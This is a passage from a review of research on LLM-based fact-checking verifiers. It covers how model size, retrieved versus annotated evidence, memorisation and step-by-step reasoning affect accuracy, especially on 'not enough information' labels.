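The same group removed the search step in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026). They chose 300 AVeriTeC claims: 105 supported, 105 refuted, 45 NEI and 45 in the dataset's fourth category, conflicting evidence. Each judge usually received eight passages, which mixed the annotators' questions and answers for the claim with some written for other claims. The researchers turned off the models' option to write out reasoning before answering.

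| Judge | Right (of 300) | Supported (of 105) | Refuted (of 105) | NEI (of 45) | Times it answered NEI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 186 | 72 | 74 | 33 | 93 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 156 | 44 | 73 | 38 | 151 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 157 | 44 | 76 | 36 | 139 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 99 | 19 | 38 | 42 | 218 |

The larger Qwen model did worse than the smaller one because it chose "not enough information" (NEI) so often. When it chose "supports" or "refutes", it was right 81% of the time, compared with 75% for the smaller model. The two did equally well on refuted claims. The overall difference comes almost entirely from the supported claims, 59 of which the larger model labelled NEI.

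One of these claims names two men who were jailed for eight months for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence describes the incident and the sentences but refers to the men only as "the pair". The smaller model treated the missing names as a minor gap and answered "supports". The larger one answered "not enough information" because nothing linked those names to the event. The prompt told both models to answer "supports" only if the evidence established the whole claim, so the larger model followed its instructions more literally than the annotators followed theirs.

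The researchers developed the prompt with the smallest model, and they acknowledge that a prompt tuned for the larger one might close the gap. All the models also ran in compressed form, which may not affect them equally. The results therefore don't show that larger models are worse verifiers.

### Deciding when the evidence is insufficient

The opposite error appeared when Pavlíček and colleagues replaced the small Wikipedia stores with all of Wikipedia. The table shows how many claims the system labelled correctly.

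| Reference label | Small store | All of Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER: NEI (34 claims) | 24 | 6 |
| FEVER 2.0: NEI (31 claims) | 25 | 8 |
| FEVER: supported or refuted (66 claims) | 57 | 56 |
| FEVER 2.0: supported or refuted (62 claims) | 44 | 45 |

Almost all of the loss was on "not enough information" (NEI) claims. The system now got 51 of the 65 wrong, answering "supports" or "refutes" on 48 and producing no usable answer on the other three. The same thing happened on 714 claims that the researchers had never used before. With all of Wikipedia to search, the system got only 67 of the 238 NEI claims in that set right.

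The system had seemed so much better at first because of what the small stores contained. For 39 of the 65 NEI claims, the small store held nothing about the claim's subject. Passages about other people and places are easy to dismiss, and the system got 38 of these claims right. For the other 26, the store held related sentences that annotators had marked as evidence for a variant of the same claim, and the system got only 11 right. Its high score had come mostly from labeling claims NEI when the passages were about something else, the same shortcut that models learn from random sentences in training. A search of all Wikipedia nearly always finds the right subject, so the shortcut no longer works.

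Related passages are hard to label "not enough information" because a search selects passages that resemble the claim. Suppose the claim is that a school had 40 pupils in 1920, and the search returns a sentence saying it had 55 in 1931. The sentence looks like a contradiction because the school matches and the numbers differ, but it doesn't establish how many pupils there were in 1920. A sentence about the school's opening in 1920 might instead look like support. In both cases the verifier has to notice, without any cue from the passage, that the 1920 pupil count is missing.

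### Could the annotators have missed the evidence?

Another possible explanation is that Wikipedia does contain enough evidence to settle some of these claims and the annotators missed it. In that case the system would be right and the reference label wrong. Pavlíček and colleagues didn't check whether the 48 verdicts were justified, so they report only that agreement with the labels fell.

Some of the labels are probably wrong, since FEVER's annotators missed some of the evidence. But correct NEI answers fell from 49 to 14, so missed evidence could explain the whole drop only if more than half of the 65 labels were wrong. Missed evidence also can't easily explain the errors in the small stores, where the system got 15 of the 26 claims with related sentences wrong. Annotators had already found those sentences and marked them for a variant of the claim.

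Differences in the standard of proof probably explain some of the errors too. Under FEVER's guidelines, the Shakira example is NEI, but many readers would answer "refutes", and a language model might as well. The audit's judge was stricter than the annotators about some inferences, but it could be looser about others. Someone would have to read the 48 verdicts next to their passages to find out how many are defensible.

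Searching more did not solve the problem. One version of the system chose its own searches, using about eight or nine model calls for each of the 714 new claims. It labeled 90 of the 238 NEI claims correctly, up from 67, but this gain was smaller than its loss on supported and refuted claims. Its overall accuracy was 1.5 points lower, a difference too small to be reliable. It also delivered the complete annotated evidence less often than a single search did.

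### Answers from memory

Taking the evidence away tests for unfounded verdicts more directly. Pavlíček and colleagues removed every annotated answer for the claim from the packets they gave their judges, leaving only passages written for other claims on similar topics. The expected label for all 300 claims was therefore NEI. The smaller Qwen model still gave a different verdict for 43 of them (14%) and the larger one for 21 (7%). Two versions of a procedure in which several model calls propose and check quotations did so for 38 and 25 claims.

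In one of those verdicts, the procedure answered "refutes" because of a passage that had little in common with the claim beyond a number. The claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, and one of several passages, written for an unrelated news story, mentioned a prank website called React 365. The procedure treated this as proof that the claim came from a prank site. Both single judges correctly answered NEI.

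However, both models' verdicts matched the reference label more often than chance. The smaller model matched it on 27 of 43 verdicts and the larger model on 17 of 21. Supported and refuted claims each made up 35% of the sample, so random verdicts would have matched about a third of the time. Some of the substitute passages may have been relevant to the claims. The models may also have known the answers from their training data, or guessed from the wording. The test doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

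*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* provides stronger evidence of memory. The researchers gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the same prompt with no evidence, with retrieved evidence and with the annotators' evidence. They used small samples from AVeriTeC and ClimateCheck, which pairs social media posts about the climate with scientific abstracts.

| Evidence | AVeriTeC accuracy (63 claims) | ClimateCheck accuracy (55 claims) |
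|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 69.1% |
| Retrieved | 38.1% | 60.0% |
| The annotators' | 87.3% | 70.9% |

A verifier that judged only the evidence would have answered NEI to every claim in the first row. Clues in the wording of the claims can explain part of Claude's success. A simple classifier that saw only the claims was right 55% of the time on AVeriTeC and 60% on ClimateCheck. Claude beat it by a little on ClimateCheck and by about 26 points on AVeriTeC, though the samples differ. Fact-checking organisations had published verdicts on the AVeriTeC claims, and Claude may well have been trained on those verdicts.

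The fall to 38.1% is harder to interpret. The paper takes it as proof that poor retrieval is the bottleneck. But if the retrieved passages didn't settle a claim, NEI was the correct label for those passages, and the scoring counted it as an error. The model may have become less accurate about the world because it had started to judge the evidence. Without a breakdown by label, we can't tell whether the fall came from this, from passages that misled the model, or from both.

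Relying on memory is a problem even when the verifier gives the right label, because a reader who follows the cited passages will not find the reason for it. If the verifier learned from much the same text as the model whose answer it checks, it may also share that model's mistakes, and then its "supports" is not independent confirmation. What the verifier remembers can also go out of date, as it would if Japan started charging for ambulances.

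What language models retain from training may also help explain why search helps more with some claims than others. Pavlíček and colleagues cite *Web Retrieval Agents for Evidence-Based Misinformation Detection* (Tian, Yu and colleagues, 2024), which found that a web search agent improved verdicts on political claims but not on FEVER claims. FEVER's facts come from Wikipedia, which most language models were trained on, whereas many political claims concern recent or obscure events.

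### Annotated and retrieved evidence in biomedicine

Related but inconclusive passages are especially common in medicine, where a search for almost any claim returns research on the same disease or drug. In *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts*, Deka and Singh (2026) tested verifiers on 1,752 health claims from five datasets. They compared results for the claim alone, with abstracts retrieved from the research database PubMed, and with its reference evidence. The table gives the average macro-F1 for three language models that output only a label, and for classifiers trained on biomedical text.

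| Evidence | Language models | Trained classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.331 | 0.547 |
| Retrieved abstracts | 0.343 | 0.386 |
| Reference evidence | 0.648 | 0.692 |

The language models can clearly use good evidence, since their score nearly doubles with it. Retrieved abstracts hardly help them, and the classifiers do much worse with the abstracts than without any evidence. For the classifiers, adding the abstracts turned a right label into a wrong one for about 28% of claims and corrected a wrong one for only about 15%. (Their score with reference evidence may be too high, because a third of the test claims share their evidence text with claims elsewhere in the dataset.)

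For claims with a known source article, the search returned that article among its first ten results only 22% of the time. The retrieved abstracts raised the language models' macro-F1 from 0.118 to 0.502 on PubMedQA, whose questions come from research abstracts, but lowered it from 0.257 to 0.224 on PUBHEALTH, which contains public health claims from the news. A news report or an official guideline may settle such a claim when no abstract does.

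Deka and Singh describe two ways a verifier can misuse an abstract on the right topic. It can treat the shared topic as support and answer "supports" too often, or treat the absence of direct evidence as contradiction and answer "refutes" too often. Their average scores don't show which of these happened, and as in the Claude experiment, a correct NEI for an irrelevant abstract may count as an error. The gap between 0.343 and 0.648 therefore measures what the whole system would gain from better evidence rather than how badly the models read the abstracts.

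The gap is large outside medicine too. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, replacing retrieved evidence with the annotators' evidence raised the accuracy of two Llama models by 14 to 22 points on four datasets. Models are sometimes less accurate with retrieved evidence than with none. On ClimateCheck, adding it to the same prompt lowered the accuracy of the smaller Llama model by 24 points and the larger one by 19. On AVeriTeC, it raised their accuracy by 22 and 7 points, respectively.

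### Scores for each label

Verifiers perform unevenly across labels, and overall scores hide this. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* reports F1 for each label. The table shows these scores for AIC CTU and SANCTUARY, the winner and runner-up of the 2025 AVeriTeC contest, and for Llama 3.1 70B with passages from a simple keyword search.

| Dataset | System | Supports | Refutes | NEI |
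|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC | AIC CTU | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.21 |
| | SANCTUARY | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.19 |
| | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| SciFact | AIC CTU | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| | SANCTUARY | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| ClimateFEVER | AIC CTU | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| | SANCTUARY | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.48 |

(The table omits ClimateCheck because the paper's scores for its separate labels don't average to the macro-F1 it reports.)

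All three systems do badly on NEI in AVeriTeC, partly because NEI claims are so rare there that wrongly labeling even a few of the many refuted claims as NEI sharply lowers precision. Rarity can't explain AIC CTU's NEI score of 0.18 on SciFact, where the labels are fairly balanced and SANCTUARY scores 0.67 on the same claims.

A system can also score well on NEI without recognising that evidence is missing. On SciFact, the simple classifier that saw only the words of the claims reached an F1 of 0.63 for NEI, compared with 0.53 for Llama with evidence. The wording of these claims evidently helps predict the label.

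Pavlíček and colleagues report that no system in the 2025 AVeriTeC contest officially scored above 0.1 on either NEI or conflicting evidence. These scores are probably lower than the table's because a correct label earned credit only if the system had also found suitable evidence.

### The order and amount of evidence

A verifier can change its label when the same passages are presented in a different order. Pavlíček and colleagues asked the smaller Qwen model about each of their 300 claims five times, reordering the passages each time. It gave the same label all five times for only 200 claims. The order should make no difference, so for each of the other 100, at least one label depended on something irrelevant.

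Order may not be the only reason labels change. In the audit, the researchers sent the judge the same text twice for each of the 293 claims, with settings meant to make its answers repeatable, and 20 labels still changed. They suspect that the way the server stored earlier requests affected the labels, but they didn't confirm this. The changes largely cancelled out, and accuracy moved by only one claim per dataset. A difference of a few points between two verifiers on a hundred claims may therefore mean very little.

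The effect of length is harder to isolate, because adding passages also changes the content of the evidence. The audit applied the same limit of eight passages and 16,000 characters to the small stores and the full collections. Longer evidence is therefore unlikely to explain the unfounded verdicts with all of Wikipedia. A better explanation is that the passages resembled the claims more closely.

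### Why studies disagree about the more common error

Researchers who test verifiers with sufficient evidence mostly find unnecessary "not enough information" answers, since a verdict can't be unfounded when the evidence settles the claim. Unfounded verdicts are the main error found by researchers who supply related but inconclusive passages. The audit found both errors with the same model and claims by changing only the collection it searched.

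Findings about model size also conflict, and neither of the two results here justifies a general rule. In the 300-claim study, the larger Qwen model answered NEI more often than the smaller one, both with and without the annotated evidence. Pavlíček and colleagues contrast this with *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study of question answering in which large models tended to give wrong answers when the context was insufficient, while small ones abstained or made mistakes even when it was sufficient. The difference in tasks might matter, because a question calls for an answer, whereas a verification prompt offers NEI as one of the normal options.

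The two Qwen models seem to differ mainly in how readily they decide, and which one does better then depends on the mix of claims. Leaving out the conflicting claims, the smaller model was right on 69.5% of the supported and refuted claims and 73.3% of the NEI claims. The larger model was right on 55.7% and 84.4%. If q is the share of NEI claims in a collection, their accuracies are equal when

0.695(1 − q) + 0.733q = 0.557(1 − q) + 0.844q,

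which gives q ≈ 0.55. The smaller model would be more accurate on any collection with fewer NEI claims than that, and the larger one on any collection with more.

This calculation treats all errors as equally bad. If an error on an NEI claim counts three times as much as any other, the break-even point falls to about 29%. That is close to the share of NEI claims that Niwa and colleagues found in language models' answers, so the choice between these two models for checking such answers could depend on how much harm an unfounded verdict does.

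## Does step-by-step reasoning make verifiers more accurate?

In the 300-claim study, Pavlíček and colleagues turned off the models' option to write out their reasoning. Turning it on could plausibly prevent some of the models' errors. A language model writes text piece by piece, and each new piece can draw on everything it has already written. Writing an explanation before the label, called chain-of-thought (CoT), therefore lets the model use its intermediate results when it chooses the label.

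In work on verification, "reasoning" can mean four different things:

- A prompt can ask the model to think before it answers, for instance with the sentence "Let's think step by step." The model itself stays the same.
- A prompt can contain worked examples, each with a claim, its evidence, a short explanation and the label. Besides showing the model how to explain a label, these examples show it which standard of proof to apply.
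- Developers can train a verifier on rationales, which are written explanations that accompany a label, so that it writes one for every claim.
- Developers can train a general-purpose model to write long chains of thought for difficult problems, such as those in mathematics and programming. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are early examples of these "reasoning models".

Results from prompting a verifier to reason step by step may not hold for training it to do so, and vice versa. A prompt mostly brings out skills a model already has, whereas training can add new ones.

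### How reasoning could help or hurt

Reasoning should help most when the label depends on something that no single passage states. To verify that the founder of Acme was born in France, a model must connect three passages, which is easier once it has written down that Mira is the founder and that she was born in Alder. Reasoning should also help with arithmetic, because a model that has written "two classes of twenty make 40 pupils" only has to compare that total with the number in the claim. The model that miscounted the American golfers might have counted correctly if it had listed the five players first.

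But each step can also introduce a mistake that later steps build on, or a remembered fact that isn't in the passages. A model can also reason its way to the wrong label by accepting too little evidence or demanding too much. For example, a claim might say that a school had 40 pupils in 1920, when the only passage says it had 55 in 1931. A model could reason that schools tend to grow, so 40 sounds right for 1920, and answer "supports" when the correct label is "not enough information" (NEI). If a passage did give 40 pupils for 1920, an overly careful model could object that the number might leave out boarders, and answer NEI. A model that answered without step-by-step reasoning might have got both right.

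### One-sentence explanations from older models

Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues used their 1,500 pairs of claims and evidence to test whether writing an explanation helps. The pairs come in equal numbers from three datasets. VitaminC has simple claims, each with about one sentence from Wikipedia. CLIMATE-FEVER has climate claims made online, each with about eight sentences from Wikipedia. PHEMEPlus has rumours from social media, each with about as much text as in CLIMATE-FEVER, but from news articles.

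Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each labeled every claim under several prompts. The table shows the number of wrong labels per 500 claims for the prompts without worked examples, calculated from the published error rates.

| Dataset | Model | Label only | Explanation, then label | The same, plus "Let's think step by step" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VitaminC | Claude 3 Sonnet | 74 | 55 | 61 |
| | GPT-4 | 66 | 61 | 58 |
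| | GPT-4o | 61 | 52 | 53 |
| CLIMATE-FEVER | Claude 3 Sonnet | 92 | 123 | 148 |
| | GPT-4 | 56 | 108 | 116 |
| | GPT-4o | 72 | 99 | 113 |
| PHEMEPlus | Claude 3 Sonnet | 104 | 108 | 114 |
| | GPT-4 | 110 | 112 | 116 |
| | GPT-4o | 108 | 101 | 104 |

Explanations improved all three models' results on the simple Wikipedia claims but worsened them on the climate claims, where GPT-4 made almost twice as many errors with explanations as without. They made little difference on the rumours. Adding an instruction to think step by step made results slightly worse in eight of the nine comparisons.

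Worked examples didn't change this pattern. With examples in the prompt, GPT-4o mislabelled 62 climate claims when it gave only the label and 98 when it also wrote an explanation. But adding examples reduced errors in six of the nine cases even when the model wrote no explanation, perhaps because they showed it what the annotators counted as support.

Explanations did the most harm on climate claims when the label depended on abduction, a plausible guess from partial evidence. They raised the error rate on these claims by 14.76 percentage points, averaged over the prompts with and without examples, compared with 4.36 points on claims that needed only deduction. On VitaminC, explanations lowered the error rate for deductive claims by about two points. The dataset has only about 30 abductive claims, and their results changed by one to three claims in either direction. On PHEMEPlus, GPT-4 and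 GPT-4o improved by an average of 1.46 points on deductive claims, while Claude got 2.81 points worse.

The models couldn't answer NEI, so these results don't show that explanations made them worse at judging evidence. A model that writes that the evidence never mentions Pluto may choose "refutes" when the reference label is "supports". If NEI had been an option, the same explanation might have led to a defensible answer. Of the 102 abductive climate claims, 88 are labelled "supports", so a model that became stricter would lose points on most of them. Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues did find that models tended to write flat assertions where the evidence called for a hedge, and often refuted the claim as a result.

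The experiment also provides little evidence about long reasoning, because even the prompt with "Let's think step by step" asked for only a one-sentence explanation. That is enough to mention a missing fact but leaves little room to weigh it.

### Training a small model on rationales

Training on explanations had a much larger effect on ThinknCheck, a small verifier that Rao and colleagues built from a one-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. GPT-4o mini wrote a short explanation and a label for each of 30,400 claim-document pairs from the development set of a collection of verification benchmarks. The researchers kept the 24,100 cases in which its label matched the benchmark's. They trained one copy of Gemma to write the explanation and then the label, and another to give only the label for the same examples. There were two labels, supported and not supported, so guessing would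 give a balanced accuracy of 50%.

| Version of the model | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained, label only | 55.7% |
| Untrained, with a prompt to reason first | 51.4% |
| Trained on labels only | 57.5% |
| Trained on rationales and labels | 78.1% |

Prompting the untrained model to reason made it worse, though the researchers tried only one such prompt. Training it on rationales improved it enough to match the much larger MiniCheck model, which scored 77.4%.

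The difference of 20.6 points between the two trained copies probably overstates the benefit of reasoning, because the copy trained on labels improved surprisingly little. It gained only 1.8 points from 24,100 examples. The MiniCheck model with 770 million parameters also writes no rationale, yet it learned to verify well from 35,000 examples, so training on labels can evidently work for small models.

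On the scientific claims in SciFact, ThinknCheck had a balanced accuracy of 64.7%, the large MiniCheck model 50.0%, and the copy trained only on labels 21.7%. To score 21.7%, a model must choose the wrong answer far more often than chance, or give answers that the scoring program can't read and counts as wrong. Rao and colleagues take the result to confirm that reasoning helps with unfamiliar subjects, but don't explain why the copy scored so far below chance. A fault in the training, the answer format or the scoring seems more likely than a real inability. If the same fault affected the main benchmark, the true benefit of the rationales is smaller than 20.6 points.

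Learning to write rationales also didn't teach ThinknCheck to calculate. Rao and colleagues turned school mathematics problems into 2,634 claims, half of them with a wrong result. The model judged 52.2% of them correctly, barely better than guessing. Its accuracy rose to 61.0% when they added 398 arithmetic and 614 scientific examples to the training data. The rationales apparently have to contain the kind of step that the claims require.

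Rewarding a model for correct labels worked less well than training it on written explanations. When Rao and colleagues trained the original model with rewards for the right label and the right format, its score fell to 52.6%. A copy that had already learned from written explanations fell to 74.2% after training with the same rewards, and it often answered "supported" just because the claim reused the document's wording. These results are consistent with the gains from rewards in *Veri-R1*, where the models were three times as large and also earned rewards for citing the right evidence.

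To find out how much reasoning is best, the researchers sorted ThinknCheck's answers into ten equal groups by explanation length. Accuracy was highest in the middle groups. When its explanations were very short, the model answered "supported" too readily, often because the claim and document shared words. When they were very long, it was too cautious and missed claims that the document supported. But a model may write more because a claim is hard, so shortening a long explanation wouldn't necessarily correct the label. Testing that would require having the same model check the same claims under different length limits.

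### Reasoning drift on numerical claims

A model can start towards the right answer, then abandon it because of a detail that doesn't matter. Chungkham, V and colleagues (2025) call this reasoning drift in *Think Right, Not More*. In one example, the claim is that money sent home by Kenyans abroad reached a record of over 400 billion shillings in 2021. One passage confirms the figure, and another gives the total as 3,718 million US dollars, which is about the same amount. The model treated the two figures as contradictory and labelled the claim "conflicting".

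They looked for drift in explanations for 100 claims from QuanTemp, a dataset of real-world claims that involve numbers. GPT-4o mini made the initial judgements, which were right only 69% of the time, and two people corrected them. About 34% of the claims showed drift. This is the share of claims with faulty explanations, not wrong labels, and it depends on which details the annotators considered unimportant.

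One possible remedy is to have the model write several explanations and choose among them. Chungkham and colleagues generated ten for each claim. They compared a majority vote over the ten labels with a selector, a small language model that scores each explanation and picks the best. They had trained the selector on explanations for other claims, marking each as good if it led to the fact-checkers' verdict and bad otherwise. To reduce computation, they also tested a version that wrote ten explanations only for claims that seemed complex. The table shows macro-F1 on QuanTemp, whose labels are true, false and conflicting.

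| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| One explanation | 44.8 | 47.3 |
| Majority vote over ten | 46.2 | 45.1 |
| Selector's choice from ten | 53.2 | 49.2 |
| Selector, complex claims only | 53.9 | 51.0 |
| Perfect choice from ten | 72.9 | 66.0 |

Voting made little difference because repeated attempts often contain the same mistake. If a model has probability p of labelling a claim correctly on each independent attempt, the chance that at least two of three attempts are right is

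p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

If three independent explanations each have a 0.6 chance of leading to the correct label, a majority vote is correct with probability of about 0.65, so voting helps a little. It hurts when each explanation's chance is 0.4, because the vote's chance falls to about 0.35. In one case, nine of the ten explanations led to the wrong label, and only the selector could have chosen the correct one.

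The selector could have learned which labels fact-checkers tend to give, rather than how to recognise good reasoning, because its input includes the claim and the proposed label as well as the explanation. With GPT-4o mini, the cheaper version raised F1 for false claims, the most common kind in the dataset, from 63.1 to 72.6, but lowered F1 for true claims from 40.7 to 36.2. The upper limit in the bottom row is also generous, since ten varied attempts at a question with three possible answers will sometimes include the right one by luck.

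Every method in the table uses written reasoning, so the study can't show whether these models would have done better without it. It does suggest that more reasoning about minor details doesn't help. When the researchers had Llama also break each claim into smaller questions, the selector's macro-F1 fell from 53.2 to 51.8. They attribute the drop mainly to questions about points that weren't central to the claim.

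### Models trained to reason at length

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared several reasoning models with standard models from the same companies on 6,137 claims that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had investigated. The models had to choose one of PolitiFact's six ratings, from "true" to "pants on fire", or answer "not enough information". They received either no evidence or six summaries of PolitiFact articles.

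| Standard model → reasoning model | Macro-F1 without evidence | Macro-F1 with summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 0.26 → 0.38 | 0.90 → 0.91 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 0.25 → 0.31 | 0.89 → 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 0.32 → 0.29 | 0.88 → 0.88 |

Reasoning could still help when a model has to work out a label from passages that don't state it, but neither condition tested this. Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the search found the article about the claim 98% of the time. Models given evidence therefore mostly had to find the matching summary and copy its verdict, which takes hardly any reasoning. Models without evidence had to rely on memory.

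It's also unclear from the study how reasoning affects NEI. DeVerna and colleagues counted NEI as correct when the search had missed the matching article, which happened for only about 3% of the claims. Both standard and reasoning models had low precision and recall on that label.

### Reasoning about missing information

Other evidence suggests that training a model to reason can make it worse at noticing that it lacks information. Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on their benchmark, AbstentionBench, which draws questions from 20 datasets and includes many that nobody could answer from the information given. *Solving Versus Verifying* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) lists among the benchmark's main findings that reasoning training worsened abstention by 24% on average, even in subjects where reasoning models excel.

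Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, found the same pattern in six pairs of models, each made up of a reasoning model and an ordinary version trained to follow instructions. Some of the questions were school mathematics problems with a necessary number removed. The ordinary versions were better at abstaining from unanswerable questions than at answering the others. The reasoning models were better at answering, even though their prompt included a warning that information might be missing and an instruction to stop as soon as they noticed.

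The reasoning models needed at most about a quarter of the text they wrote to identify the missing information, but they kept writing. Tsvilodub and colleagues also tested 83 people, who spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. The models wrote at least as much for the unanswerable ones, and probably more.

The researchers therefore trained several small reasoning models with a reward that penalises any reasoning after the model has established whether information is missing. The penalty doesn't apply to the useful reasoning before that point, so the method avoids the very short explanations that worked badly for ThinknCheck. Abstention improved by 14.7% on average and the reasoning became 44% shorter, while the models could still answer. Some of the improvement may come from practice at abstaining, because about 60% of the training questions were unanswerable.

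In these tasks, though, models answer questions, while a verifier checks claims against evidence. Sadowski and Chudziak's experiment with tax cases shows how much the instruction can matter. They removed a necessary fact, such as the taxpayer's income, from 78 cases and asked six models to calculate the tax or decline to answer. The four models that reasoned first declined in 27% to 92% of the cases, and the two that answered directly declined in 60% and 85%, so reasoning made no obvious difference.

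The researchers then prompted the same models only to check whether the facts were sufficient and consistent. Each model now flagged missing information in at least 95% of the 78 cases. But the models also flagged it in 80% of the original cases, which contained everything needed for the expected answer. For example, they flagged a case for not mentioning the taxpayer's age or whether the taxpayer was blind. A strict tax adviser might ask about both, but a verifier that applied this standard would answer NEI to almost everything.

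A verification prompt is more like an instruction to check the facts than an instruction to calculate. The finding that reasoning models abstain too little when they answer questions may therefore not apply to verifiers, which could abstain too often. Two Qwen models in the 300-claim study answered "not enough information" too often even without reasoning, and reasoning might make that worse by extending the search for gaps in the evidence.

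### Comparisons with all three labels

The most useful experiment would run a verifier on the same claims and passages with and without reasoning, and report recall separately for "supports", "refutes" and "not enough information" (NEI). Few studies come close to this. *Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence* (Nayakanti, Gupta et al., 2026) uses ContractNLI, in which annotators checked the same 17 statements against each of several hundred contracts. Its labels are "entailment", "contradiction" and "not mentioned", which correspond to supports, refutes and NEI.

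The nine-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5 labeled 75.3% of 2,091 test pairs correctly when the prompt asked only for the label, and 74.7% when it also asked for quotations and a short piece of reasoning. The difference is about a dozen pairs, and it combines the effects of reasoning and quoting. The paper gives recall for each label only for the longer prompt, so the effect of reasoning on recall for "not enough information" is unknown.

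Nayakanti and colleagues also trained one copy of the model on only the correct labels and another on explanations with quotations that had led to the correct label. The table shows every version's recall for each label with the longer prompt.

| | Supports | Refutes | NEI | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88.9% | 76.4% | 59.0% | 74.7% |
| Trained on rationales | 88.6% | 73.6% | 71.5% | 79.7% |
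| Trained on labels only | 91.1% | 83.2% | 89.5% | 89.6% |

Both kinds of training helped mainly with NEI, but labels alone worked much better than rationales, the reverse of the result for ThinknCheck. One difference is that ThinknCheck learned from a stronger model's rationales, whereas the model in this experiment wrote 80% of its training rationales itself, so they could teach it little that was new. The rationale method also discarded 253 difficult examples because no attempt reached the right label, while the copy trained on labels could learn from most of them.

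The repeated statements may also have favoured training on labels. A program that ignores the contract and looks up the most common label for each of the 17 statements is right 65.9% of the time. A model that sees many labels for the same statement can learn how the annotators judged it, including how strict they were. A verifier that checks new claims from generated text can't rely on this. The comparison also used only one training run of each kind, so another run could change the gap.

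Two other studies with an "uncertain" or NEI label add only indirect evidence. In *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3 8B judge claims as true, false or uncertain without retrieved evidence. It was right on 63.5% of 750 claims when it judged them directly. Accuracy fell to 58.5% when it wrote and scored arguments for and against each claim and a formula combined the scores into a label. Training a separate model to score the same arguments raised accuracy to 67.7%, so the lower accuracy came largely from the original scores.

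Wang and colleagues report that reinforcement learning improved their verifier's F1 on all four AVeriTeC labels, while several strong competitors rarely predicted NEI or conflicting evidence. But their verifier already reasoned and searched before that training, so the gain doesn't measure what reasoning adds. The verification prompt used by He and colleagues also requires step-by-step reasoning. There is therefore very little direct evidence on how prompting a verifier to reason changes recall for each of the three labels.

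### When reasoning is worth using

Step-by-step reasoning can correct an error only if the error comes from skipping a step that the model can perform. For a capable model, such steps are likely to include connecting passages, converting currencies and counting the items in a list. A small model may first need training on explanations that contain these steps, preferably written by a stronger model.

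Step-by-step reasoning is less likely to help when the model and the annotators apply different standards of proof. The model that did not treat "the pair" as the two men named in the claim had already identified the missing names as a gap in the evidence. More reasoning would probably have produced a longer account of the same gap, whereas an instruction about missing names could have changed the label. Worked examples can also convey such a rule, without requiring the model to write out its reasoning for each new claim.

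A fair comparison tests both approaches on the same passages, including some that are on topic but inconclusive. If recall rises for "supports" and "refutes" but falls for NEI, or the reverse, the model may just be answering NEI less or more often. A gain in one without a comparable loss in the other is better evidence that it judges the passages more accurately. Training on rationales achieved such a gain in the contract experiment, with 113 more correct NEI labels and only nine fewer correct "supports" and "refutes" labels.

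## Does the final label follow from the reasoning?

In one example from the audit by Pavlíček and colleagues, the final label was wrong even though the search and the reasoning had gone well. The FEVER claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The search found the sentence that annotators had marked, which says the holiday honours those contributions. The judge assessed this passage as refuting the claim and reached the same conclusion in its written reasoning, but it labelled the claim "supported". A fixed rule in the software then looked for a passage that the judge had assessed as supporting the claim, found none, and changed the label to "not enough information" (NEI).

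For five of the 33 claims in the audit that ended as NEI despite complete evidence, the reasoning led to the conclusion that the evidence refuted the claim, which matches the reference label, but the judge's label was "supported". Two of the five contain a negation, as in "incapable of". Negation makes this error more likely because a passage that agrees with the positive statement, for example that Labor Day honours workers, refutes the negated one.

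Other models make the same mistake. When Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten judges identical passages, eight of the ten sometimes answered "supports" or "refutes" although every passage they had confidently assessed pointed to the opposite label. This happened in 27 replies, fewer than 1% of the total. In 19 of them, the passage assessments pointed to the reference label, so the judge had assessed the evidence correctly and then given the wrong label. This was true of all 14 mismatches from the three Qwen models but only five of the 13 from other models, so the assessments aren't always more reliable than the final label.

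### A label written before its justification

Pavlíček and colleagues print the judge's prompt in their 300-claim study, and the audit used the same version in its main test. The instructions are in a sensible order: assess each passage, estimate how much of the claim the evidence covers, then choose a label. The reply format reverses that order, with the label first, followed by a confidence score, the coverage estimate, a short justification and finally the assessments of the passages.

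When the model writes the label before the justification, it can base the label on the claim and the passages, but not on the justification, however convincing that turns out to be. It also can't go back and change the label. On the Labor Day claim, the judge probably chose "supported" too quickly, worked out the negation while justifying its choice, and could no longer correct the label.

Some of the judge's longest replies point to the same problem. In the test on 714 new claims, 38 replies reached the length limit while the judge was still weighing a label it had already given. Those first labels were right for only 14 of the 38 claims, about as many as random guessing would get right if the three labels were equally common.

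Pavlíček and colleagues didn't test the opposite order, so this explanation is unproven. It may also not explain all 27 mismatches, because the ten judges used an earlier version of the prompt. Moving the label to the end is still easy to try, but the justification would then become chain-of-thought reasoning, which has mixed effects on accuracy.

### Rules that replace a label with NEI

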